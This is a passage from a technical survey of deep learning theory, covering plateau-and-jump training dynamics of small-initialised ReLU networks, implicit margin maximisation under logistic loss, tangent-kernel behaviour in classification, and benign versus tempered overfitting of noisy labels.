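ln(1/ε)/|D_j|.

If no other neuron has grown yet, its squared length then follows

d(ℓ_j²)/dt = 2|D_j| (1 − ℓ_j²/|D_j|) ℓ_j²

and levels off at |D_j|, where the neuron fits every example in S_j exactly. Growing from 10 to 90 per cent of the final squared length takes a time of 2.2/|D_j|, whatever the value of ε. Reducing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ therefore doubles the wait on the first plateau of the loss but does not make the drop that follows any slower.

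After the drop, the fitted examples no longer affect the other neurons. Those neurons keep the length they have gained, turn towards their remaining examples and grow more slowly until one of them causes the next drop. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* that training becomes exactly this sequence of jumps as ε goes to zero, if time is measured in units of ln(1/ε). Their algorithm computes the jump times from the data and the starting weights without training the network. In an experiment with six neurons, 64 examples and starting weights of size e⁻⁵⁰⁰, the loss fell at the predicted times, with the first drop after about 507,000 steps.

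Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe training two-layer networks from small weights as alternating between dormant neurons aligning and active neurons reducing the loss. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) use jumps between saddles to explain why many kinds of network learn simple solutions first.

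The wait is logarithmic because two layers start small. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) also finds a logarithmic wait near every saddle in these linear networks. For deep networks with smooth activations, *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the first wait is constant if only one layer starts small, logarithmic in 1/ε if two do, and a power of 1/ε if three or more do.

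### Exponential width for the smallest norm

*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) gave the first complete result for perpendicular inputs, in the case of very wide networks. It proves that gradient flow reaches zero training error when ε is small enough. As ε goes to zero, the solution approaches an interpolator with the smallest parameter norm |θ|, the length of the vector of all weights.

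Their theorem requires at least one neuron with a positive output weight that is initially active on every input with a positive target, and at least one with a negative output weight that is initially active on every input with a negative target. Neurons of the first kind have the largest possible |D_j| among neurons with positive output weights, so they grow first and fit all the positive targets together. Neurons of the second kind do the same for the negative targets. The trained network computes the same function as a two-neuron network.

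This solution has the smallest norm because splitting targets of the same sign among several neurons never lowers the norm. A neuron with |a_j| = |b_j| = ℓ_j adds ℓ_j² to ½|θ|², and its outputs on the training inputs form a vector of length at most ℓ_j². The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so several neurons that share a set of targets add at least as much to ½|θ|² as one neuron that fits them all. The smallest possible value of ½|θ|² is therefore the length of the vector of positive targets plus the length of the vector of negative targets. For 100 targets equal to 1, ½|θ|² is 10 with a single neuron and 100 with 100 neurons that fit one target each.

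Boursier and colleagues (2022) trained a network with 60 neurons on two examples, with inputs (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1) and targets −1 and 1. The pull |D_j| is 1.12 for the negative target and 2.24 for the positive one, so the second plateau should end after about twice as many steps as the first. The loss left the first plateau after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000.

With two examples, 60 neurons are more than enough for a typical start to satisfy the condition. With 64 examples, half of them with positive targets, a random neuron meets the first requirement with probability 2⁻³³, or about one in nine billion. With 1,000 examples the probability is about 10⁻¹⁵¹. The width therefore has to be exponential in n. The theorem also requires ε to be exponentially small in n.

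### Logarithmic width for fitting the data

Dana and colleagues show that, for perpendicular inputs, a much weaker condition on the starting neurons is enough to fit the data. Each example needs at least one neuron that is active on its input at the start and has an output weight of the same sign as its target. This condition is also necessary, because no other neuron can produce the target at that input. The result holds at any starting scale if each output weight is at least as large in absolute value as the norm of the neuron's input weights, which keeps the output weight from changing sign.

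A random neuron meets this condition for a given example with probability ¼. The probability that all m neurons fail for at least one of the n examples is therefore at most n·(¾)ᵐ. For 1,000 examples, 41 neurons keep this probability below 1 per cent. Doubling the number of examples adds only two or three neurons to the required width.

The same analysis explains why the decay rate on perpendicular inputs rises from order 1/n to order 1/√n (with the loss divided by n). On the examples that a neuron fits, the tangent kernel's eigenvalues are at least a_j², which grows from its starting value to |D_j|. If the neuron fits a fixed share of n targets of ordinary size, |D_j| is of order √n. For random starts, Dana and colleagues prove only that the final rate lies between order 1/n and order 1/√n, but in their experiments with up to 2,000 examples it was close to order 1/√n.

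A network of 41 neurons can thus fit 1,000 examples, but it almost certainly doesn't reach the smallest norm. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) prove that a network of m neurons misses it with probability at least 1 − m·2⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of positive or negative targets, whichever is larger. For 64 examples and a million neurons, this probability is more than 99.9 per cent.

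This happens because a neuron that is off at an input can never switch on there. If no neuron starts on at every input with a positive target, no single neuron can fit all those targets later. Neither a larger starting scale nor a penalty on the squared weights helps. Boursier and colleagues (2025) state their gradient flow result for training with such a penalty, where the network fails to reach the minimum of the penalised loss.

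### How far from the smallest norm

Between these two widths, the network fits the data with a norm that is not the smallest but is not much larger either. Town and colleagues prove that, for very small ε, the solution satisfies with high probability

½|θ|² ≤ 5(√n₊ + √n₋)·max|y_i|,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative targets. If all targets have similar sizes, the smallest possible value also grows like √n, so the network's squared norm is within a constant factor of the minimum.

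In their proof, each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining examples of its sign, so about log n neurons fit nearly all the examples. For N targets equal to 1, the successive neurons contribute √(N/2), √(N/4), √(N/8) and so on, for a total of about 2.4√N. For 100 targets the total is 24, compared with a minimum of 10 and a total of 100 with one neuron per target.

The bound does not depend on m, and it is an open question how the norm falls as the network widens. Town and colleagues measured the norm for 32 examples. When the starting weights were very small, the squared norm approached its minimum as m increased. With PyTorch's default starting weights, it kept growing with m. Much of that growth probably has little to do with the learned function, because the default weights already have a squared norm of about m/3 before training. For 1,000 neurons that is about 333, while the smallest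 interpolating solution for these data has a squared norm of about 16.

### The same training error, different functions

In an example with eight perpendicular inputs, all with target 1, the neurons' starting sets determine both the jump times and the learned function. All output weights are positive, and times are in units of ln(1/ε) in the limit of small ε. The last column gives the network's output at 2x₈ − x₇ − x₁.

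| Examples at which each neuron starts on | Jump times | ½\|θ\|² at the end | Output at the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5; 5–8 | 0.447, 0.508 | 3.97 | 1 |
| 1–5; 5–8; 1–4 with 6 and 7 | 0.408, 0.495, 0.556 | 4.45 | 2 |
| The same three, and one neuron on at all eight | 0.354 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Eight neurons, each on at one example | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Every network in the table reaches zero training error. In the first network, one neuron fits examples 1 to 5 and the other fits examples 6 to 8. The second network has a third neuron, which grows fastest and ends the first plateau sooner, but it fits some of the examples that each of the other two would otherwise fit. Those two then grow more slowly, so this network fits the last example later and has a larger norm than the first. The third network has a fourth neuron, which fits all eight examples before the others have grown and gives the interpolator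 with the smallest norm.

The network's ability to fit the data depends on whether every example activates at least one neuron, while the function it learns depends on which sets of examples activate the same neuron and which neurons grow first. A wider network is more likely to have a neuron that many examples activate, so width continues to affect the learned function long after the network is wide enough to fit the data.

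The jumps in this example are well separated only if ε is extremely small. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the two jumps in the first row are 0.84 units of time apart, while each takes about one unit to complete. For ε = e⁻⁵⁰⁰, they are about 30 units apart.

### Whether the jumps come sooner in wider networks

In Town and colleagues' formulas, the width m affects the jump times only through the sets of examples that the neurons start with. The first jump comes at time ln(1/ε)/|D_j|, where j is the neuron with the largest |D_j|, so adding neurons to a given network can make this jump earlier but never later.

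A typical neuron is initially active on about half of the examples with its sign. If those examples have equal targets, its |D_j| is about √2 times smaller than the largest possible value, so even exponential width shortens the first plateau by only about 30 per cent compared with a typical single neuron. Subsequent jumps can happen earlier or later, as the second row of the table shows.

If K neurons share the same set and each starts at length ε, they fit it ln(K)/(2|D_j|) earlier than one such neuron would. Like Wang and Abernethy's head start for quadratic neurons, this gain disappears if the starting lengths shrink like 1/√m. It also becomes negligible relative to the plateau's duration as ε goes to zero.

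Dana and colleagues give jump times that depend explicitly on width, but only for a special initialisation. They divide the n examples into m equal groups, and each neuron is initially active on exactly one group. With the loss divided by n and mean-field scaling, the jump times grow in proportion to √(nm)·log(nm). Wider networks are slower here because only n/m examples contribute to each neuron's gradient. The last row of the table is an extreme case of this setup.

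### Inputs that are not perpendicular

Early alignment can prevent a network from fitting the data when the inputs overlap. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple data set on which a network with small starting weights never reaches zero training error, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited time. If all the useful neurons turn towards the same direction, the network behaves like a single neuron, however wide it is. Chizat and Bach's convergence theorem for infinite width does not rule this out, because it requires the neurons to keep covering all directions, and early alignment can destroy that coverage when the activation has a corner, as ReLU does.

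Weak overlap between inputs does not prevent convergence. Dana and colleagues' proof covers n random inputs whose dimension is at least of order n². Their experiments suggest that a much lower dimension is enough. In 100 dimensions, networks with a width of order log n almost always fitted up to about 2,900 examples and almost never fitted more than 3,100.

Small starting weights do not always lead to the smallest norm either, and can instead lead to few distinct neurons. Boursier and colleagues (2025) study strongly overlapping inputs labelled by a single teacher vector. With a very small penalty on the squared weights, gradient flow from a small start ends at a function that one ReLU neuron can compute, at every width above one, although a network with two different neurons would have a lower penalised loss.

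### Effective width collapse under noisy training

Neurons can also gather along a few directions when their weights don't start close to zero, if training includes noise and a penalty on large weights. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) study stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from randomly drawn examples. They add Gaussian noise to the weights at every step and penalise the squared weights. They let the width go to infinity, then the training time, and finally let the added noise shrink to zero.

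In this limit, the input weights and biases lie along at most 2P − 1 directions, each with a different pattern of signs on the training inputs. Here P is the number of ways to split the training inputs into two groups with a flat boundary, including leaving one group empty. An infinitely wide network therefore computes a function that finitely many neurons could represent, which Liang and colleagues call effective width collapse. The bound is 19 directions for ten inputs on a line and 91 for ten inputs in general position in a plane.

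The theorem covers almost any finite data set, but it assumes that the distribution of neurons converges as the noise vanishes, and it does not cover training speed. With noise, the final distribution does not depend on the starting weights, whereas under gradient flow the starting weights determine which neurons grow. Because the penalty stays positive in the limit, the network generally doesn't fit the targets exactly, and the collapse is not purely an effect of implicit regularisation.

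For n perpendicular inputs, every split into two groups is possible, so the bound is 2ⁿ − 1 directions. But under gradient flow from very small weights, at most n neurons ever grow, because each jump fits at least one new example. About log n of these neurons account for most of the fit.

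## Classification with the logistic loss

In classification, the targets are labels, y_i = 1 or −1, and the sign of f(x_i) is the predicted class. The usual loss is the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))) over the training examples. It approaches zero as every y_i f(x_i) grows but, unlike the squared loss, can't reach zero with finite outputs. Exact interpolation is therefore impossible, so "overparameterised" here means that the network can classify every training example correctly.

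### One training example

The exponential loss, exp(−y_i f(x_i)), behaves almost like the logistic loss once the outputs are large, and it is easier to solve. Take one training example with label 1, a constant tangent kernel with value K at that example, and a network that starts at zero. Then

df/dt = K exp(−f), so f(t) = log(1 + Kt) and L(t) = 1/(1 + Kt).

For the logistic loss, the output f satisfies f + exp(f) = 1 + Kt, so it soon grows logarithmically with t. At late times the loss falls like 1/t, whereas the squared loss would fall exponentially.

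Width can change K but not the power of t. Making the kernel ten times as large adds at most log 10, or about 2.3, to the output, however long training lasts.

The loss decays slowly because the gradient shrinks in proportion to it. If the step size grows in inverse proportion to the loss, the output grows linearly and the loss falls exponentially instead of as a power law. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, used such a schedule to train convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ after 9,000 passes through the data.

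At any other input x, the output is K(x, x₁)/K times log(1 + Kt). This output also grows without bound unless K(x, x₁) is zero, so training does not converge to a finite function. But the ratio between the outputs at two inputs stays fixed, and so does the predicted class at each input.

### Which direction the outputs take

With more than one example, these ratios change during training. Suppose two examples, both with label 1, have kernel values K(x₁, x₁) = 1, K(x₂, x₂) = 0.01 and K(x₁, x₂) = 0. Under the exponential loss, the network's outputs on them grow independently.

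| Time | Output at x₁ | Output at x₂ | Second output divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 10⁴ | 9.2 | 4.6 | 0.50 |
| 10⁸ | 18.4 | 13.8 | 0.75 |
| 10¹⁶ | 36.8 | 32.2 | 0.88 |

The ratio tends to one extremely slowly, which can affect predictions. If the output at a new input is the second output minus 0.6 times the first, the network assigns that input to class −1 at time 10⁴ and to class 1 at time 10⁸, although it classifies both training examples correctly throughout. Under the squared loss, the same kernel would leave less than 0.01 per cent of either residual at time 1,000.

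The margin of an example is y_i f(x_i), and the margin of the training set is the smallest margin of any example. Gradient flow converges in direction to the function with the largest margin among all functions of norm one in the kernel's function space. This function is a multiple of the smallest-norm function that satisfies y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example. This maximum-margin classifier is the counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator in regression. Soudry and colleagues proved this convergence for linear classifiers in 2018.

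A short argument in Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives the decay law for any number of examples. Let the inputs have length at most one, let γ be the largest margin that a weight vector of length one can achieve, and let L be the average exponential loss. The gradient is then L times a weighted average of the vectors −y_i x_i. That average has length at most one, and at least γ because each y_i x_i has a component of at least γ along the maximum-margin direction. Since the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient,

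1/(1/L(0) + t) ≤ L(t) ≤ 1/(1/L(0) + γ²t).

The same bounds hold for a network with a constant kernel if its parameter gradients replace the inputs. Width can change the constants in these bounds by affecting γ and the length of those gradients, but the loss always falls like 1/t.

The direction of the weights converges far more slowly than the loss. If δ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction, δ shrinks like 1/log²t, up to smaller factors. Ignoring constants, δ reaches 0.01 at t ≈ 22,000 and 0.001 at t ≈ 5 × 10¹³. Bao proves that rough alignment comes much sooner, and simulations show the same. But the proof typically guarantees only a cosine of about √γ, which allows an angle of 60 degrees when γ = 0.25.

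### Margins when all layers train

When all layers train, the tangent kernel changes and no longer defines a fixed norm. Results exist for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^p for some fixed p. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, with p equal to its number of weight layers. Rescaling all the weights of such a network changes the margin but not the predicted classes, so the useful quantity is the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by |θ|^p.

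Lyu and Li study gradient flow from the moment when the total exponential loss falls below 1, which guarantees that every training example is on the correct side. From then on, the quantity

log(1/L) / |θ|^p

never decreases. It differs from the normalised margin by at most log(n)/|θ|^p, and this difference vanishes because the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without bound. They also find the exact order of the loss and the weight norm at late times:

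L(t) ~ 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/p)) and |θ| ~ (log t)^(1/p).

For p = 1, the loss falls like 1/t, as it does for linear classifiers. For two trained layers, it falls like 1/(t log t). The extra factor of log t arises because the kernel scales like |θ|^(2p−2) and so keeps growing, but this factor is only about 14 at t = 10⁶. The exponents do not depend on width.

The theorem also implies that any direction the weights approach satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for minimising |θ|² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example. For a linear classifier, these conditions guarantee the largest possible margin. The constraints of a deeper network are not convex, so solutions with a smaller margin can also satisfy the conditions, and Lyu and Li note that such examples are easy to construct.

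Their theorem left open whether the weights approach a single direction or keep turning. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that θ/|θ| converges along a path of finite length, so the normalised margin of every training example also converges. Their proof covers homogeneous networks built from standard components such as ReLU, convolution and max-pooling, at any width and from any initialisation, once the loss is low enough. Some restriction on the components is necessary, because gradient flow spirals forever on some smooth homogeneous functions. The theorem does not cover networks with biases or skip connections, although the margins also settled in their experiment with one such image classifier.

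### Infinitely wide networks and the variation norm

Width can help with the remaining problem of reaching the largest possible margin. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) study networks with one hidden layer under mean-field scaling as the width goes to infinity. They show that, under certain assumptions, gradient flow approaches the function with the largest margin among all functions of variation norm one.

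The variation norm of a function is the smallest value of |θ|² among all networks, of any width, that compute it as a plain sum of neurons. Each neuron adds its squared length to the total, much as each coefficient adds its absolute value to the l1 norm. The norm therefore favours functions with few neurons, and for n training examples, n neurons are enough to achieve the largest margin. If only the output weights are trained, the limit instead has the largest margin in a kernel norm, which favours spreading the function over many neurons.

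The theorem requires the following:

- The starting distribution contains neurons pointing in every direction.
- Each neuron's output grows fourfold when its weights double, and depends smoothly on them. Squared ReLU qualifies after a small change of parametrisation, but ordinary ReLU does not.
- The network can fit arbitrary labels on the training inputs, and the loss has an exponential tail.
- The distribution of neuron directions, weighted by squared length, converges.
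- The relative influence of the training examples on the gradient also converges.

Whether the last two hold in this setting is an open question. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem does not answer this question, because the theorem covers finite networks and its technical conditions may fail at infinite width. Chizat and Bach also state a version for ordinary ReLU and a continuous distribution of inputs, but call one of its assumptions arguably too strong. Their 2018 convergence theorem does not answer the question either, since it assumes that the neurons themselves converge, while here they grow forever.

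Under the theorem's assumptions, the normalised margin of a finite network approaches the largest possible value as width and time go to infinity, in either order. The theorem gives no rate of convergence in width or time. Ji and Telgarsky give a finite-width version for squared ReLU. If at some moment every neuron is within ε of its final direction, and neurons of both signs still come within ε of every possible direction, then the final margin is within 4ε of the largest possible value. These conditions are hard to meet together, because neurons that gather along a few directions leave the others uncovered. The number of neurons needed to cover every direction also grows exponentially with the input dimension.

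A classifier with a large margin in the variation norm can predict well in high dimensions. In one test by Chizat and Bach, only two of 15 input coordinates carried information about the class. Networks of 1,000 ReLU neurons made fewer errors on new inputs when both layers were trained than when only the output weights were. Their error bounds suggest why. If the two informative coordinates separate the classes, halving the distance between them multiplies the bound's main term by about 6 for the variation norm, but by about 500 for the kernel norm. These are upper bounds and assume that the classes are truly separated, so they do not cover benign overfitting of wrong labels.

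### An early kernel phase and a late one

The same network can approach both kinds of maximum-margin classifier in turn. Chizat and Bach trained a ReLU network from very large starting weights with a small initial step size. At first it behaved like its linear approximation and approached the maximum-margin classifier of its initial tangent kernel. Much later, it moved on to the maximum-margin classifier in the variation norm. Ji and Telgarsky saw a similar change with 10,000 squared ReLU neurons and two-dimensional inputs. The decision boundary kept moving after the network had classified every training example correctly, and ended up far from the tangent kernel's boundary.

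The linear network with one input shows how long the kernel phase can last. Under kernel scaling and from a start at zero output, its tangent kernel is, for any loss, about

K = 2√(1 + f²/m),

where f is the output at the training input. With squared loss, f stops at its target. With the exponential loss, it keeps growing, and the kernel has increased by 41 per cent when f reaches √m. The table gives the time at which this happens.

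| Width m | Output | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8,200 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 400 | 20 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10⁴³ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

At any fixed time, a wide enough network is still in its kernel phase, but the kernel of a network of fixed width eventually grows without bound. Whether the limit is a kernel classifier therefore depends on the order in which width and time go to infinity. The kernel phase can end much sooner when the data are harder to separate, because the weights have to move further to produce the same outputs.

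Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that the kernel of a deep ReLU or residual network cannot stay close to its infinite-width limit for all time. At every finite width, some entry K_t(x, x′) differs from K_∞(x, x′) at some time by at least λ₀/(2n²), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of K_∞ on the training inputs. They argue by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive, and the outputs at all training inputs would grow without bound. Unbounded outputs require unbounded weights, which in these networks make the kernel unbounded too.

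The guaranteed gap is tiny, only 5 × 10⁻⁸ for λ₀ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, and would hardly affect predictions. The experiments suggest a much larger change. Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 2,000 on six points on a circle with alternating labels, and a network of width 500 to tell odd from even handwritten digits. In both cases the kernel kept moving away from its initial value and appeared to grow without bound, though they have not proved that it does.

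They conclude that tangent-kernel theory does not apply to classification. This conclusion is too broad, because the theorem concerns unlimited training time, and they acknowledge that wide networks stay close to the kernel early in training.

### Stopping the outputs from growing

Under the squared loss, the gradient of a wide network with kernel scaling shrinks exponentially, so the weights move only a bounded distance. Under the logistic loss with hard labels, which put probability one on a single class, the gradient in the one-example model shrinks like 1/t. Its integral over time grows like log t, so the same argument gives no bound that holds for all time. Glasgow and Bruna similarly require the total residual over training to be finite for mean-field networks. In both settings, the proof that finite networks stay close to their limit at all times requires the gradient to shrink fast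 enough.

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, give two ways to ensure this for networks with smooth activations under kernel scaling. One adds the penalty ½β|θ − θ₀|² to the loss, where θ₀ is the starting point. The other leaves out the penalty but replaces hard labels with target probabilities that are strictly positive for every class, as in label smoothing, a common technique that might use 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1 and 0. In both cases, with high probability over the random start, the network's output stays within

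C (log m)^c / √m

of its linear approximation, at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region. The exponent c depends only on the architecture. (With the standard softmax output and no penalty, the bound applies to the predicted probabilities, since adding the same number to every class's output leaves them unchanged.)

Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct class to some q < 1. For one training example with two classes, the output under the logistic loss then tends to log(q/(1 − q)), and near that value the error in the output shrinks at the rate Kq(1 − q).

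| Target probability | Final output | Late decay rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09K |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099K |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001K |
| 1 | none, grows like log t | none, power law |

Any amount of label smoothing restores exponential decay, but the decay is slow when the smoothing is weak. The penalty also restores exponential decay, even with hard labels. For K = 1 and β = 0.01, the output settles at about 3.4, and the late decay rate is about 0.04.

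The proof with the penalty resembles the argument for wide ReLU networks under squared loss. The penalty adds β to the curvature of the loss in every direction. The network's nonlinearity can reduce the curvature by at most order (log m)^c/√m, so for large m the total curvature stays above β/2. The gradient then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−βt/2), and the weights travel at most 2/β times the length of the initial gradient. A wide network's tangent kernel hardly changes within that distance.

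Without the penalty, the proof needs a lower bound on how steep the loss is away from its minimum, and the available bound is extremely small. For ten examples with two classes, targets of 0.9 and 0.1, and outputs that start at zero, the constant in the bound is 2⁻¹⁰¹ (about 4 × 10⁻³¹). The guaranteed decay rate is proportional to this constant, and the required width increases as the constant shrinks. The one-example calculation suggests that real decay is far faster, so the theorem establishes that the limit exists but does not determine how wide a network has to be.

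Plenk and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment with odd and even digits, tracking the kernel at three images. With hard labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing, it settled at a value noticeably different from its initial one. With β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even at a fairly small width.

They also trained a network on one-dimensional inputs with three classes, and found that the kernel of the raw outputs stayed constant but the kernel of the predicted probabilities did not. The probabilities are a nonlinear function of the outputs, so their sensitivity to the weights changes as the outputs change, even when the outputs follow the linear approximation closely. Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that networks with a nonlinear final layer lack a constant kernel. Plenk and colleagues avoid this problem by treating that layer as part of the loss.

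With either remedy, training ends at a finite function. For two classes and smoothed labels, gradient flow on the linear approximation ends at the same function as squared-loss regression with targets ±log(q/(1 − q)). If the network starts from zero, this is the minimum-norm interpolator of those targets. With the penalty, which is explicit regularisation, the final function minimises the classification loss plus β/2 times the squared kernel norm of its difference from the starting function. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead of their starting values, and Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found in 2020 that gradient flow then drives an infinitely wide network's output to zero everywhere.

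## Fitting noisy labels: when interpolation does little harm

If the targets contain random errors, a network with zero residual has learned the errors along with the signal. The excess error measures the damage: it is the expected squared error on new inputs minus the lowest value that any function could achieve. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort training methods by what happens to the excess error as the number of examples n grows. Overfitting is benign if the excess error goes to zero, tempered if it approaches a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. (For classifiers, catastrophic means that the error rate approaches that of random guessing.)

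Copying the target of the nearest training input is a tempered method. As n grows, the nearest input gets closer, but its target still contains noise, so the excess error approaches the noise variance. Drawing straight lines between neighbouring points in one dimension is also tempered. Each prediction is a weighted average of two noisy targets, and the excess error approaches two thirds of the noise variance. Fitting n points with a single polynomial of high degree is catastrophic.

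Networks in ordinary use seem to show tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues flipped some of the training labels in a task of telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images, then trained residual networks until they fitted every label. The error on correctly labelled test images rose with the share of flipped labels, and larger training sets did not remove it. A three-layer network failed to learn a constant function when a small share of the training labels were wrong.

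### How weak directions absorb noise

The clearest case of benign overfitting is linear regression with more inputs than examples. Gradient flow from zero weights then ends at the interpolator with the shortest weight vector. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) determined when this interpolator predicts well.

Let q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k:

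e_k = (q_{k+1} + q_{k+2} + …) / q_{k+1} and R_k = (q_{k+1} + q_{k+2} + …)² / (q_{k+1}² + q_{k+2}² + …).

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few directions dominate, both ranks are small. Let k* be the smallest k for which e_k is at least a certain constant times n. For noise of variance s², the expected excess error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

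s² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The second is the error from using the weak directions to fit the remaining noise, and it is small if there are far more weak directions than examples.

Suppose there are n = 100 training examples, with five strong directions of variance 1 that carry the whole signal and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, and the weak parts of different inputs are almost perpendicular. The tangent kernel matrix is therefore close to the matrix of the strong parts plus 10 times the identity. Ridge regression on the strong parts with a penalty of 10 uses this matrix, so the interpolator learns nearly the same strong coefficients. It uses the weak parts of the inputs to fit the ridge regression residual, which is mostly noise.

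The weak part of a new input is almost perpendicular to those of the training inputs, so the stored noise adds only about 0.01s² to the expected squared error on that input. The five strong coefficients add about 0.04s², bringing the total to about 0.05s². This is close to the 0.06s² given by the general formula with k* = 5 and R₅ = 10,000.

### Why the slow rates should be nearly equal

Each eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is the rate at which the residual decays along the corresponding eigenvector. In this example, five eigenvalues average about 110 and the other 95 lie between about 8 and 12. By time 0.03, gradient flow has fitted about 96 per cent of the signal but only about a quarter of the noise along the eigenvectors with the smaller eigenvalues.

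The weak directions vary across the table, while the strong ones stay the same. The errors come from an approximate formula that Mallinar and colleagues use for kernel regression. The noise column is in multiples of s², and the last column is in multiples of the signal's variance.

| Weak directions | Variance of each | Slow decay rates | Excess error from noise | Excess error from lost signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
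| 100 | 0.1 | 0 to 40 | 20 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 5 to 17 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 8 to 12 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 810 to 1,210 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 8,100 to 12,100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The slow rates average about 10 in each of the first three rows. With only 100 weak directions, some rates are close to zero, and fitting the noise along those directions takes very large weights, as it does for random features when m is close to n. Spreading the same total variance over more directions makes the rates more equal and the noise less harmful. Bartlett and colleagues prove in general that once e_k exceeds a constant times n, the kernel eigenvalues from the weak directions all lie within a constant factor of one another.

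The last two rows have much faster decay and much worse predictions. The weak parts of the inputs are so long that the interpolator uses them to fit the signal as well as the noise, and the signal fitted this way does not help predict new inputs. To rule this out, Bartlett and colleagues require e₀ to be small compared with n. In the table, e₀ is 15 in the first three rows, 1,005 in the fourth and 10,005 in the fifth.

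Benign overfitting requires a few fast directions that carry the signal and many slower ones whose rates are close to each other. The overall speed doesn't matter, because multiplying every variance by the same number changes neither the effective ranks nor the fitted function.

Overfitting can be benign even when the slow directions are extremely slow. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances that fall like exp(−k/τ), plus a small constant ε in each of p directions, with p much larger than n. Overfitting is benign if the total εp is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The number k* grows only like τ·log(n/(εp)). Dividing ε by 1,000 makes the noise take about 1,000 times as long to fit but adds only about 7τ directions to k*.

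When there are infinitely many directions and their variances do not change with n, overfitting is benign for few patterns of variance. Among variances of the form 1/(k^α log^β(k + 1)), it is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. Even then, both noise terms shrink only as fast as 1/log n.

### Kernels in a fixed input dimension

A wide network under kernel scaling behaves like linear regression on its parameter gradients, so the spectrum of its tangent kernel plays the part of the variances. Mallinar and colleagues find that if the kernel's eigenvalues fall like i^(−α) with α above 1, the excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches

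(α − 1)s².

When the eigenvalues decay as i^(−α), with α > 1, the effective rank e_k is about k/(α − 1). This makes k* proportional to n, so the ratio k*/n stays constant and the error from fitting noise does not vanish as n grows. If the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, overfitting is catastrophic.

For ReLU tangent kernels on inputs from a d-dimensional sphere, α is 1 + 1/d, which gives an excess error of s²/d. Overfitting is tempered in every fixed dimension, but the excess error is only about a tenth of the noise variance for d = 10 and a hundredth for d = 100. The derivation treats the kernel's eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, which is questionable in low dimensions. The Laplace kernel's eigenvalues fall at the same rate, and in one dimension its interpolator approaches straight lines between the data points. The formula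 gives an excess error of s² in this case, but the correct value is ⅔s².

Rigorous results confirm that interpolation with these kernels is not benign. Rakhlin and Zhai proved in 2019 that interpolation with the Laplace kernel keeps a positive excess error in any fixed dimension, and later work by Buchholz and by Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit covers other kernels. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, study one-input networks that fit the data with the smallest weights, without assuming a fixed kernel. They find that overfitting is again tempered when measured by average absolute error, but that the full picture is more complicated.

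Adding a narrow spike to the kernel removes the problem. Suppose that the spike adds ρ to K(x, x′) when the two inputs coincide and almost nothing when they are even slightly apart. The kernel matrix on the training inputs becomes K(X, X) + ρI, while K(x, X) hardly changes at a new input x. The prediction there is

K(x, X) (K(X, X) + ρI)⁻¹ y,

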